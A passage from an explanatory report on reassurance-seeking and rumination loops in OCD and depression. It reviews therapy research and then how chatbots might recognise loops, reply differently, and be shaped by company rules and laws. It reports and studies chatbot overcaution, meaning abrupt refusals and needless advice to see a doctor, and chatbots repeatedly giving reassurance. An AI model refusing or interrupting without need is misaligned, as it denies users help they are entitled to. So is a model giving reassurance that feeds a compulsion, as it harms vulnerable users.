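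This is better evidence about accommodation than the correlations between relatives' behaviour and patients' symptoms, because the researchers got parents to change and then saw children improve. It still doesn't settle how much accommodation matters. SPACE parents reduced their accommodation more than the other parents did, yet their children's anxiety was not clearly lower. SPACE also teaches parents to be supportive while they withdraw accommodation, so either change could have helped. Without an untreated group, we can't tell how many of the children would have improved anyway.

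In a second trial, almost the same share of children responded to the standard programme (70%) as to a lighter version (68%). That trial had no untreated group either. A trial listed in Veeva's *Parent based treatment for adolescent anxiety* should be more informative because it compares SPACE with 12 sessions of a different programme of education and support for parents. If SPACE does better, attention from a therapist can't fully explain its effect.

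The 2020 trial was also about anxiety disorders, not OCD. Veeger and colleagues note that SPACE has been tested less rigorously in young people with OCD, and they designed a study of 25 young people with OCD who had not benefited from therapy, had dropped out or had been unable to start. Parents and children answer four short questions three times a week before, during and after treatment. Their answers should show whether the OCD begins to ease when parents start carrying out their plan or earlier, while they are only discussing it.

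### Support instead of reassurance

Therapists have traditionally told the partners of adults with OCD to stop giving reassurance. Adam Radomsky and Rachael Neal at Concordia University have worked on an alternative in which the partner still doesn't answer the question but helps the person cope with the distress. If Tomas asked whether he could have hit someone, Ana might say, "I can see this is horrible for you. You've got through evenings like this before, and I'll sit with you for a while."

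*How Do I Say This?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019) compared the two approaches in an experiment. While a partner watched, 102 participants did a kitchen task designed to make them worry about safety, then sought reassurance from the partner to decide whether everything was safe. Half got the usual refusal to reassure, and the other half got support. Those who got support found their partner's response far more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations. They also tended to ask for less reassurance, but this difference was only 0.33 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

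The experiment covers one worry in one session, so it can't show whether support weakens the habit. But the supported participants asked no more often than the others, and if anything less often. This goes against one reason for being strict, the fear that any warmth will encourage more questions.

People also prefer support. In *What do you really need?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019), 179 participants and people close to them read descriptions of both methods. Both groups rated support as more acceptable and chose it more often when they had to pick one. Acceptability matters in practice because Ana has to keep the method up every evening for months. The method people prefer on paper may not be the one that helps them most, though, since reassurance is popular too.

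In another experiment, published in 2025, 36 people with OCD imagined asking for and getting reassurance, and asking for and getting emotional support, in varying order. They expected a weaker urge to seek reassurance after support. They also expected to feel calmer, closer to the other person, and more as if the two of them were fighting OCD together. These are predictions about imagined conversations, and a person in the middle of an attack of doubt may feel differently about being offered support instead of reassurance.

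Some of the patients Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed did not recognise a boundary between support and reassurance, and it can be hard to maintain in practice because a clever questioner can turn support into reassurance. If Ana says she'll sit with Tomas, he may ask whether she would be this relaxed if she thought he had hurt someone. Any reply she gives, or her face while she thinks, could serve as an answer.

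### When the answers stop suddenly

Suppose Ana reads about accommodation online and decides that evening never to answer Tomas's questions again. Tomas doesn't know why. Like the patients in the interviews, he will probably become more frightened and keep asking, or ring his sister instead. A depressed person who asks whether she is loved and gets no answer could reasonably take that as a no.

Psychologists expect a habit to get worse for a while when its reward disappears. For example, someone whose coin gets stuck in a vending machine presses the button harder before walking away. An unprepared helper is most likely to give in during this period. If Ana refuses five times and answers the sixth, she teaches Tomas that asking six times sometimes works. Refusing abruptly and then giving in after an hour could therefore be worse than answering at the start.

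It is unclear how often this happens. Neal and Radomsky write that there is little controlled research on strict refusal, although it has long been standard advice, and that some case studies describe bad emotional and behavioural consequences. None of these trials compared withdrawals that the family announced in advance with unannounced ones. The case for letters and plans rests on clinical experience and the success of whole programmes that include them.

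### From "why" to "how"

Not asking makes sense for someone who wants a yes or no, but what Daniel should refrain from after his breakup is less obvious, since he does much of his ruminating alone and has good reason to think about what happened. Edward Watkins, a psychologist at the University of Exeter, argues that the style of thinking matters more than the topic. Abstract thinking is about causes and meanings in general, as in "Why me?" Concrete thinking is about a particular event and what to do about it. Psychwire's *Rumination-focused CBT* gives "How did this happen?" as an example of a concrete question.

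If Daniel asks why his relationships always fail, any answer will be about his whole character. If he asks how the conversation in April went, he may recall that Sofia raised moving to another city, that he made a joke, and that she went quiet. This gives him something limited to regret and perhaps something to do differently, though it doesn't explain the breakup either.

Watkins turned this idea into an exercise called concreteness training. The person picks a recent, mildly or moderately upsetting event and imagines it in sensory detail, noticing what was particular to that occasion. Next they go through how it unfolded, including warning signs and anything they did that affected the outcome. Finally they decide on specific next steps. They practise daily with a recording until the concrete style becomes a habit.

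*Concreteness training reduces dysphoria* (Watkins and Moberly, 2009) reports a pilot study in which people with persistent low mood did a week of relaxation exercises, with or without concreteness training. Those who did both had a larger drop in depressive symptoms. In a later trial, 121 depressed patients from general practices in Devon continued their usual care, while one group also practised concreteness training and another practised relaxation. Both groups practised for at least six weeks, with one long session with a trainer and up to three phone calls. Afterwards, both were less depressed than patients who had only their usual care, though by some measures the advantage of concreteness training had faded three months later.

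The longer version is rumination-focused cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapist asks when Daniel starts ruminating, what sets it off, and what it lets him avoid, whereas ordinary cognitive therapy for depression would examine whether his thought "I ruin everything" is true. If he usually starts around nine in the evening, when he would otherwise have to ring a friend, the therapist may help him plan the call. The therapist also has patients vividly recall times when they were completely absorbed in an activity, because that state is incompatible with rumination.

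*Rumination-focused cognitive-behavioural therapy for residual depression* (Watkins, Mullan and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of this therapy in 42 patients who still had symptoms despite taking antidepressants. All received usual care, and half also had up to 12 sessions of the therapy. Six months after the start, 62% of the therapy group were in remission, compared with 21% of those given usual care alone, and 9.5% had relapsed, compared with 53%. The trial was small, Watkins both developed the therapy and supervised it, and the comparison group didn't get as much attention, as the researchers acknowledge.

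In 2020, *Group rumination-focused cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT) v. group CBT for depression* reported a harder test, comparing group versions of this therapy and ordinary CBT in 131 outpatients. Patients in the rumination-focused groups were somewhat less depressed after treatment, by 0.38 standard deviations, but not six months later. They did not ruminate less than the others.

| Treatment | Compared with | Depression afterwards | Rumination afterwards |
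|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness training plus relaxation, one week | Relaxation alone | Lower | Possibly lower |
| Concreteness training, Devon | Usual care | Lower | Lower |
| Concreteness training, Devon | Relaxation | No clear difference | Lower |
| Individual rumination-focused therapy | Usual care | Lower | Lower |
| Group rumination-focused therapy | Ordinary group therapy | Slightly lower | No clear difference |

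Teaching people to think differently about their problems seems to help them more than usual care, but it is unclear whether it helps because they ruminate less. In Devon, concreteness training reduced rumination more than relaxation did without reducing depression any further, while the group trial found the reverse. Both comparisons were small enough to miss a real difference. Across 36 trials with 3,307 participants, ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy also reduced repetitive negative thinking by a moderate amount (*The effects of cognitive-behavior therapy for depression on repetitive negative thinking*).

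The therapists in these trials taught patients to catch and redirect their own thoughts. A friend who only asks "how" questions is doing something much less thorough, which none of the trials tested.

### Retelling an event or seeing it differently

Experiments on single conversations more closely resemble talking to a friend. In *When Chatting About Negative Experiences Helps—and When It Hurts* (2020), Lee, Kross and colleagues studied people who discussed a bad experience in an online chat. Some were prompted to recount what had happened and the emotional details, and others to look at the experience from a broader perspective. Those who took the broader view felt less bad afterwards and had a stronger sense of closure.

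They also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". The researchers think this wording helps people step back from an event. If Maja had asked Leila what she would tell a younger cousin who had been left out of a party, Leila might have started talking this way.

The listener can also suggest a new way of seeing the event. Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, had participants write about a stressful event, either emotionally or in a way that already reconsidered it. Participants then got a message that offered another way of seeing the event, a purely sympathetic message, or no reply. Among those who had written emotionally, the message with another view reduced distress. The purely sympathetic message worked no better than no reply, although people liked receiving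 it. Among those who had already begun to reconsider the event, the type of message made no difference.

This agrees with Rimé's findings on venting. It also suggests that a listener should pay attention to how someone is talking before offering a new perspective, since some people don't need one. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether they brought up the same event again the next week.

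These results partly conflict with Watkins's. He trains people to recall an upsetting event in detail, while Lee and colleagues found that recounting the details made people feel worse than stepping back from them. This may be because concreteness training also takes people through the event in order and ends with something to do, whereas someone asked only what happened and how it felt can keep going over it indefinitely, as co-ruminating friends do. Watkins's method was also for depressed patients who practised daily, while Lee and colleagues' was for a single chat. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, so a listener who wants to help Daniel can't be sure whether to ask what exactly happened in April or how he'll see it in five years.

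### What the helpers have to work with

These methods depend partly on a plan made before the distress begins, which the people involved take for granted. Tomas agrees on a calm afternoon that Ana won't answer questions about the drive, so when she declines at night she is keeping a promise to him. SPACE is a partial exception, because the child doesn't have to agree to the plan. But the parents do agree on it with each other and the therapist, and they tell the child in the letter what is coming.

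A relationship also seems to matter, at least for reassurance. Jane has some reason to believe "I'm sure you can handle this" from a father who has seen her get through other bad nights, and she can see that he is still there in the morning. The relationship may matter less for rumination, since the Devon patients had only about three hours of contact with a trainer and did the rest with a recording and a workbook. No trial has tested whether the method still works without the plan or without the relationship, so their importance is an inference from how therapists work.

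The helper also has to remember what happened before. An ordinary answer may be right the first time Tomas asks about the bump, and only someone who knows that he asked an hour ago can tell that the plan now applies. The therapist needs last week's prediction to compare with what happened, and Jane's parents need their diary to see which demands have grown. If Tomas rings his sister, who has never heard of the plan, she will probably tell him that of course he didn't hit anyone.

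## How a chatbot could recognise a loop and answer it differently

A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations is much like Tomas's sister, who has never heard of the plan. It would have to recognise that he is asking again before it could answer differently.

### Signs of a loop

Some signs appear within one conversation, while others emerge only over days.

| Sign | Example | What a chatbot needs to detect it | Innocent explanation |
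|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in new words | "Would I have felt it?" after "Could I have hit someone?" | The current conversation | The first answer was unclear |
| A new detail that reopens the question | "But the radio was on" | The current conversation | The detail matters |
| A request for certainty or a percentage | "Are you 100% sure?" | A single message | The user has a decision to make and needs the odds |
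| Shrinking relief | A new doubt within a minute of the fifth answer | The time of each message, preferably over several days | The user types fast |
| Hours of talk | Still discussing the drive at 1 a.m. | A clock | The user enjoys the company |
| A return with the same fear | The drive again on Thursday | Memory across conversations | Something new has happened |

A single sign means little. A chatbot needs memory across conversations only to notice that a user has returned on another day, but that memory also makes the other signs easier to interpret. A woman who asks twice on Monday whether a mole looks normal may just be careful. If she also asked twice on each of the previous six evenings, she is probably not learning anything new.

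A chatbot can't easily detect that a conversation has lasted for hours. A language model receives text, and unless the product adds the time to each message, forty messages look the same whether they were exchanged over twenty minutes or five hours. In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, an OCD therapist who had questioned AI through the night about a baby's sleep remarks that AI can't tell the time very well.

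Relief is even harder to recognise, because only the user feels it. A chatbot has to guess from the user's wording and from how soon they raise another doubt. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients record what set off each question, what they asked and how they felt afterwards. From such a record, a patient could see that each answer helps less than the last.

Recognising a reworded question is technically easier. Software can convert each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and compare the lists. A second language model could also check the whole conversation for a repeated fear, which would help when the wording changes completely.

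Models can identify reassurance seeking when asked. GPT-5.4 did so for Wang's thesis, though Wang's search phrases had made the task easier. But when GPT-5.4 replied to posts it had labelled as reassurance seeking, it usually didn't point out the pattern. This may often have been the right choice, since each post was a first message. Still, a company can't assume that a model will act on every pattern it can recognise.

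The topic of a question gives some further clues. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could respond differently to questions typical of common types of OCD, such as fears about contamination. But a nurse may ask about contamination for her work, and many obsessions fit no common type. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults with OCD for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. One thought that, because everyone's obsessions and compulsions differ, an AI would need a great deal of work before it could help without doing harm.

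### Whether the task is finished or just feels right

People with OCD also use chatbots in ways that help their treatment, such as thinking up exposure exercises. Refining a list of exercises once is useful, but someone who revises it all evening until it feels "just right" may be performing a compulsion, even though every message is about therapy.

Zaboski and colleagues propose four tests for telling a useful task from reassurance seeking. The most important is how the person knew when to stop, because a useful task ends when it is finished, while reassurance seeking ends when the person feels a certain way. Hailey could have sent her email once it was polite and clear, but asking "How about now?" could end only when she felt sure.

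A chatbot could also check whether its answer would remove the user's doubt. If it helps Tomas plan a drive over the crossing at dusk, he still has to drive it without knowing how it will go. Telling him whether the crossing is safe would remove the uncertainty that the exercise was meant to provoke.

Zaboski and colleagues would also check whether the person is gradually learning to manage without the chatbot, and whether the conversation carries out a plan agreed with a therapist. Rehearsing what to do when the urge to check arises would meet the second test, but asking the chatbot whether an exercise in the plan is a good idea would not, because it would replace the therapist's judgement with the chatbot's.

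The four tests overlap, so they should not be treated as a checklist. A use that passes all of them is unlikely to be maintaining the disorder, but one that fails the test of when to stop is a reason for concern even if it passes the other three. It is not yet known whether the tests reliably separate real cases.

The tests are for clinicians, who can ask a patient about them, but a chatbot could borrow the idea by settling on an end point at the start. If Hailey uploaded her email, the chatbot might ask what would make it ready to send. If she answered "polite and under a hundred words", she could tell when it was finished. If she can only say that she needs to feel certain, more revisions probably won't help.

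People can also test themselves before they type. The Sheppard Pratt therapist suggests asking whether the question feels urgent, whether it is meant to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether that feeling is closer to distress than to curiosity. Someone who mostly answers yes should go back to what they were doing and wait for the distress to ease. Answering honestly is hard at such a moment, and the writer in Prospect slipped despite knowing the risks.

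### A ladder of replies

A chatbot has several options between answering every time and refusing outright. They run roughly from mild to firm, and the chatbot could use firmer ones as signs of a loop accumulate, often combining two or three in one message.

| Reply | What a chatbot might write to Tomas | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once and fully | "From what you describe, a pothole is far more likely than a person." | People without a disorder recall no significant return of doubt after reassurance |
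| Decline to repeat the answer, with care | "You sound really frightened. I've told you what I think, and I won't go over it again." | In an experiment, people found support much more helpful than a plain refusal, but it did not clearly reduce their questions |
| Name the pattern | "Each answer seems to help for a few minutes, and then a new doubt turns up." | Therapists explain this as part of treatment, so its separate effect is unclear |
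| Express confidence | "This is a horrible feeling, and you can get through the evening with it." | Parents in SPACE do this and their children improve, but the parents also stop accommodating |
| Turn from "why" to a next step | "What were you going to do tonight before this started?" | Concreteness training reduced rumination more than relaxation did, after weeks of practice |
| Suggest a pause | "Leave your phone in another room for an hour." | In Rachman's experiments, urges to check usually faded within a few hours |
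| Point to a person or therapist | "A therapist who treats OCD can help with nights like this." | Exposure therapy helps many patients who complete it |

A full first answer matters because people with OCD ask more insistently when an answer sounds evasive. Early in treatment, for example, the Sheppard Pratt therapist explains to clients with unwanted sexual or violent thoughts that such thoughts are common, and then doesn't repeat it. According to the therapist, chatbots tend to give this reassurance every time because they respond as if the person doesn't have OCD.

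The same therapist might later respond to a client's fear of being a terrible person by joking that yes, they absolutely are. This can work when the two know each other and have agreed on what they are doing, but it could be dangerous coming from a chatbot that is talking at midnight to someone it can't see.

The ladder is for repeated doubts and regrets, not emergencies. Zaboski and colleagues stress that clinicians must distinguish unwanted thoughts of harm from suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot would have to do the same. A suicidal person needs help immediately, however many times they have written before.

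No trial has tested the ladder with a chatbot. All the evidence in the table comes from people helping other people or from patients practising with a trainer. In SIM-VAIL's simulated conversations, rewriting one reply improved the later ones only slightly, so one good reply is unlikely to be enough.

### The drive home, answered differently

If Tomas sent his three messages about the bump to a chatbot that uses this ladder and has no record of earlier evenings, it could answer the first one like this: "That sounds frightening. From what you describe, a pothole is far more likely than a person. I can't see the road, so I can't be surer than that, even if you ask again. If you saw or heard someone, I'd ring the police now, but otherwise I wouldn't do anything more tonight."

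This reply is almost as comforting as the original, but the chatbot states its limits straight away, so Tomas can't discover ten minutes later that it has never seen the road and treat this as a flaw in the answer. It also tells him when to act using only what he already knows, whereas the advice to look at the bumper in the original conversation sent him outside with a torch.

Then he writes that the radio was on. The chatbot could reply: "It seems the same fear has come back. I've told you what I think, and I'm not going to go through it again with the radio added, because I expect you'd feel better for ten minutes and then find something else to worry about. It's a miserable feeling, but it usually eases without another answer."

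The reply doesn't tell him whether the radio matters, because "The radio makes no difference" would be one more reassurance. But two questions are weak evidence of a loop, and a driver without OCD might reasonably find this reply irritating. A chatbot without memory might do better to answer the radio question briefly and keep the firmer reply for his next message.

If Tomas still goes outside and finds the scratch, the chatbot could write, "I can't tell where the scratch came from, and I doubt we can settle it tonight. You've asked three times and gone out with a torch, and you're more frightened than when you started. You could leave your phone in another room for an hour and sit with Ana, without asking her about the drive. If you have many nights like this, a therapist who treats OCD can help."

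The reply directs him to Ana for company and is meant to keep her from becoming the next person he asks for reassurance. It gives him no list of possible causes to examine and doesn't end with a question or an offer to continue. The reply would be a serious mistake if he had hit a cyclist, so the first message has to include the instruction about ringing the police.

With memory and a plan, the chatbot could say less. If Tomas had asked it on a calm Sunday not to answer questions about his driving, it could just remind him of that request, as Ana does. It could also mention his message from last Tuesday saying the fear had gone by breakfast. Without a record of past conversations, a chatbot has no basis for the kind of confidence Jane's father has in her.

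### The breakup, answered differently

Daniel isn't asking for a yes or no, so declining to repeat an answer would make little sense to him. When he mentions that Sofia was quiet in February, the chatbot could reply: "I could think of a reason for that, and for any other weekend you describe, but we'd both be guessing. It's not surprising that you miss her. If evenings are the worst, is there someone you could ring tonight, or something you could do that would hold your full attention?"

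The question at the end is about what he will do, so he can answer it by closing the chat. The reply would be too brisk if he were telling someone about the breakup for the first time. The chatbot would then do better to listen, and perhaps to go through one conversation with Sofia with him step by step, as Watkins's patients do. After the fifth evening on the same subject, he has less to gain from another explanation.

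Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested a longer and more structured way of moving from a problem to a next step. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, 100 employees of a large American technology company discussed a stressful situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which took them through 11 questions. They first described the situation, their most troubling thought, how it made them feel, and what they then did or avoided, and summarised how these were connected. The chatbot then asked whether the situation justified such strong feelings and how else they could look at it.

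The chatbot could acknowledge what people wrote and ask for missing details, but it didn't offer advice or interpretations of its own. At the end it gave a short summary and told them the structured part was over. The conversation therefore had an end point that didn't depend on how anyone felt. Daniel's usual conversations, whether with a chatbot or in his own head, have no such end point.

Participants' stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and some said the exercise had helped them find concrete next steps. Others found it scripted, and participants disagreed about how long it should be. There was no comparison group, so writing about the problem for the same length of time might have worked just as well. The researchers measured stress immediately before and after the session, so the results can't show whether people returned to the same problem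 that night.

### What users and therapists can set up

Many chatbots let users save instructions that apply to every conversation. Someone with OCD can use these to set in advance how the chatbot should respond when they seek reassurance, without the chatbot having to infer that they have a problem with it. The Sheppard Pratt therapist recommends an instruction that ChatGPT suggested. It first states that the user has OCD, then continues, "Please do not give reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates." It also asks the chatbot to redirect such questions towards tolerating uncertainty and resisting the compulsion.

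Users can also word individual questions more safely, for example by asking a chatbot to help them spot possible compulsions in a situation without saying whether the fear is true. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that the standing instruction could tell the chatbot to direct patients who repeat questions back to their therapist.

Models follow these instructions imperfectly, and the Sheppard Pratt therapist warns that users may have to repeat them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which models drifted from their instructions in longer conversations, when someone in a loop needs them most. To prevent this drift, they told their model to draft each reply, check that it fitted the current question, and revise it if it didn't. A company could add a similar check for reassurance, though the researchers didn't measure how much theirs helped.

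A distressed user can also open a new chat without the instruction, or switch to another company's app. If every chatbot refuses, the user may take the questions to search engines, forums or relatives.

The settings can become part of the disorder. Zaboski and colleagues warn that a patient may keep testing whether the chatbot still withholds reassurance, which would be a new form of checking. Barkhuff found a post describing related behaviour. Its writer spent a lot of time wording prompts so that the AI would not miss any detail, and got stomach aches from worrying that it might.

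Telling a company about one's diagnosis carries a privacy risk too, and the free version of a product may lack the memory or settings that the plan depends on. For these reasons, Zaboski and colleagues treat settings as an extra. They give priority to changing what the patient does, in steps that resemble exposure therapy:

1. The patient asks one question only, with no follow-up for reassurance and no rewording to get a more certain answer.
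2. The patient makes small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later without consulting it at all.
3. The patient does the same with more important decisions.

After each step, the patient and therapist review whether the feared outcome happened and whether the distress was bearable. A limit of one question is easy to understand but easy to get around. Tomas could put the bump, the radio and the scratch into a single long message, or spend an hour perfecting it. So the therapist would need to ask both whether he kept to the limit and how he used his one question.

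Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated whether these strategies are practical, acceptable or effective. Some evidence suggests that patients would accept the general arrangement. Many of the people with OCD whom Mokhtar and colleagues interviewed were open to adding AI to their care, for example to monitor symptoms, as long as a human supervised it. But the interviews took place in 2024 and were about AI in treatment generally, and a chatbot that tracks symptoms is easier to accept than one that refuses to answer late at night.

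### What companies have done

Some companies already remind users how long they have been chatting. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify people after an hour. In August 2025, OpenAI added a message to long ChatGPT sessions asking whether it is a good time for a break, which users can dismiss. Barkhuff proposes a stricter approach, in which the chatbot would pause a conversation that has lasted for hours and stop answering questions the user keeps repeating.

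OpenAI's announcement gave no results on whether people who saw the reminder stopped, or whether they came back ten minutes later. Even a reminder that reliably ended sessions might do little to reduce reassurance seeking. Tomas can complete several rounds of the loop in half an hour, and a break between rounds is part of the loop unless he uses it to resist asking again.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, rather than decide for them. This could help someone who relies on ChatGPT to make their decisions. But for Daniel, who has been thinking the breakup through since April, more questions and points to weigh would continue the loop.

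Companies also publish general rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not be sycophantic, and since October 2025 it has discouraged replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, comes closer to the problem of loops. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person is, someone people return to because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

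A rule about compulsions is useful only if the model can recognise a compulsion. In Wang's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the pattern of reassurance seeking more often than the other models, but did so in fewer than half of its replies. The Reddit post about ChatGPT refusing further reassurance suggests that a general-purpose chatbot sometimes interrupts a loop. The post doesn't show why ChatGPT refused or whether the person felt better the next day.

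Chatbots may do this less reliably in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A model might therefore answer the first request carefully and the thirtieth less carefully, even though someone in a loop needs more care as the requests repeat.

### What the laws require

New York, California and China all require some chatbots to show regular reminders. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a reminder that the chatbot is not a person. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) adds a suggestion to take a break, but only for children and teenagers. China's Interim Measures require a reminder about time spent for users of any age, as Just Security notes. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translates the measures in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*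 (2026).

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the reminder | All users of AI companions | Users of companion chatbots whom the operator knows to be minors | All users of human-like services that offer continuing emotional interaction |
| When | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours | At least every three hours | After every two hours of continuous use |
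| What it tells them | They are not communicating with a human | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | Pay attention to how long they have been using the service |
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

Few loops would last long enough to trigger any of these reminders, since most people in the Belgian survey said their conversations lasted half an hour or less. Someone who asks about the stove 30 times in an evening, in short bursts, might never reach two hours of continuous use.

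The reminders also have a different purpose. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that they are meant to keep people from becoming emotionally attached to an AI they have started to treat as human. Tomas knows he is talking to a machine and asks because it seems to know about cars. A reminder might help people more if they feel the AI has a mind.

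It isn't always clear which chatbots the laws cover. New York exempts systems used mainly for research, technical assistance or greater efficiency, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. China exempts work assistants and services that answer factual questions, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. But a request for reassurance can express no emotion and look just like a factual question, as when someone asks "Can you catch HIV from a door handle?" for the twentieth time.

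One requirement in China's rules depends on the user's behaviour instead of elapsed time. When a provider notices that a user is becoming overdependent or addicted, it must prominently remind them that the content comes from AI. Providers must also let people leave easily and may not keep them talking when they try to leave. The rules prohibit "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence or damage real relationships. A chatbot that answered Tomas all night might break that prohibition, though the rules don't mention repeated questions.

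None of the three laws requires companies to show that their reminders work. From July 2027, California's operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how users responded to a suggested break. China requires providers to carry out safety assessments in certain cases, such as when they launch a service or reach a million registered users, and these must cover how long people use the service. That information could show whether sessions are getting shorter, but not whether people return with the same worry.

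Newer laws go beyond reminders, at least for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 10 September 2026 that will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots. The law, which OpenAI supported, also amends the section of state law that contains the three-hour reminder. A time limit ends a conversation that a reminder would only interrupt, although a teenager can still continue with a search engine or a friend.

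New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive replies, apart from some with a narrow business or technical purpose. If the operator knows a user is under 18, the law bans flattery, sycophancy and questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. If Daniel were 16 and the operator knew it, a chatbot could no longer keep him talking by asking, unprompted, how the breakup had made him feel.

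Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, considers the bans broadly worded. She finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

The same law may make loops harder to recognise. It prohibits chatbots from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that the minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Hochul presented this as a way to protect sensitive information, and it could also prevent a chatbot from bringing up bleak thoughts a minor shared the day before. But a chatbot that follows the rule could not tell a 15-year-old that she asked about the same symptom last night, and it might not be allowed to take into account that she has OCD and once asked it not to reassure her.

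## What interruption costs, and who pays

Any chatbot that interrupts loops will also interrupt some people who aren't in one. How often this happens depends on how well the chatbot recognises loops and how rare they are.

### False alarms

Suppose people have 100,000 emotional conversations with a chatbot, and 2% of them are loops. A detector catches 80% of the loops and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. These numbers are invented.

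| | Interrupted | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Other conversations | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies about 95% of all conversations correctly, but only about a quarter of the conversations it interrupts are loops, because other conversations outnumber loops by 49 to 1. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same problem with detecting mental health emergencies. It compares them to a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

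If memory of earlier conversations helped a detector cut the share it wrongly flagged from 5% to 1%, there would be 980 false alarms, and 62% of interruptions would be right. But developers would first need experts to agree on which conversations to interrupt. Clinicians who judged replies to serious mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

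The harm from the 4,900 false alarms depends on how the chatbot interrupts. There are about three false alarms for every correct interruption, so interrupting does more good than harm only if a false alarm harms a user less than a third as much as a correct interruption helps. If a chatbot gently asks a recently widowed woman what she had planned for the evening, she may be briefly annoyed but keep talking about her husband. If it refuses to discuss him any further, she loses that conversation. A detector accurate enough to trigger the question could therefore be far too unreliable to trigger the refusal.

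A mild interruption also gives the chatbot more information. Suppose 80% of the people in loops ask again after it, but only 10% of the others do. The chatbot could then keep its firmer replies for the 1,770 conversations in which people ask again, of which 72% would be loops. The remaining 490 would probably include people who keep asking because something really is wrong.

### Lost relief and rejection

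Tomas loses the few minutes of calm that another answer would have given him. A therapist also asks him to give this up, but he agrees to it in advance and does it in steps. A chatbot may withhold reassurance from someone who is alone at one in the morning, and no trial has yet shown that this helps. The calm wouldn't have lasted, though, since people with OCD recall that their doubt soon returns. That is a weaker justification for interrupting someone whose trouble is real and continuing, like the man who asked ChatGPT every day how to stop worrying while his father had cancer treatment, and who may need comfort every day because the cause of his worry persists.

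An interruption can also feel like rejection. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to judge cases in which a chatbot had refused someone. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the refusals 3.6 on average and professionals 4.1. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.1) better than the same-day effects (3.5).

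These ratings fit the idea that a refusal hurts at first and may help later. But participants were guessing at the effects on other people, and the cases came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025), a viewpoint article without new data, argues that an abrupt refusal can leave people feeling ashamed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking help later. Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot explain its limits before a sensitive topic comes up. When it reaches a limit, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain that the limit is "about how I'm designed, not about you", and offer a choice of next steps.

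An early explanation would suit Tomas because he would know what to expect. Other parts of the proposal were designed for crises and could prolong a loop. For example, the chatbot asks how the user feels about the limit and ends by saying that they can continue the conversation when the user comes back. Daniel could easily take this as a reason to write again about February.

### Unanswered health questions

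A person who has asked about harmless chest pain 20 times can still have a heart attack. If one in 500 of the 6,500 interrupted conversations involved something urgent, a flat refusal would leave 13 people without advice they needed. A chatbot that declines to repeat an answer about health therefore has to say which new symptoms would change that answer.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that telling everyone to see a doctor as a precaution is harmful, especially to people with anxiety or OCD. It can lead to needless appointments and tests, and to constant monitoring of symptoms. The researchers also suspect that this advice protects companies from liability more than it protects users.

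Guo and colleagues agree that people with OCD should avoid seeking reassurance from chatbots. When they scored chatbots' answers, they counted direct reassurance as neither good nor bad, because it may bring relief now but hinder recovery later. They object to leaving the whole responsibility with users, many of whom don't know they have OCD. They cite two studies in which people were diagnosed about 5 and 13 years after their first symptoms.

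Their own data are limited. In August 2025 they asked three chatbots 21 questions based on the worries of two co-authors who have or had OCD. Each test was a single question and answer. Google's Gemini suggested an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, ChatGPT in 19% and Alibaba's Qwen in none. One co-author labelled all the answers, and a second person who labelled ten of them agreed only moderately.

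The examples are more useful than the percentages. In one, a user with chest pain explained that doctors had found it harmless more than 20 times and had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini still recommended seeing a doctor if the user was worried. ChatGPT replied that an emergency was unlikely, advised against going to hospital unless symptoms were new or severe, and suggested ways to manage anxiety. This reply is close to a good interruption, although it also recommended seeing a cardiologist.

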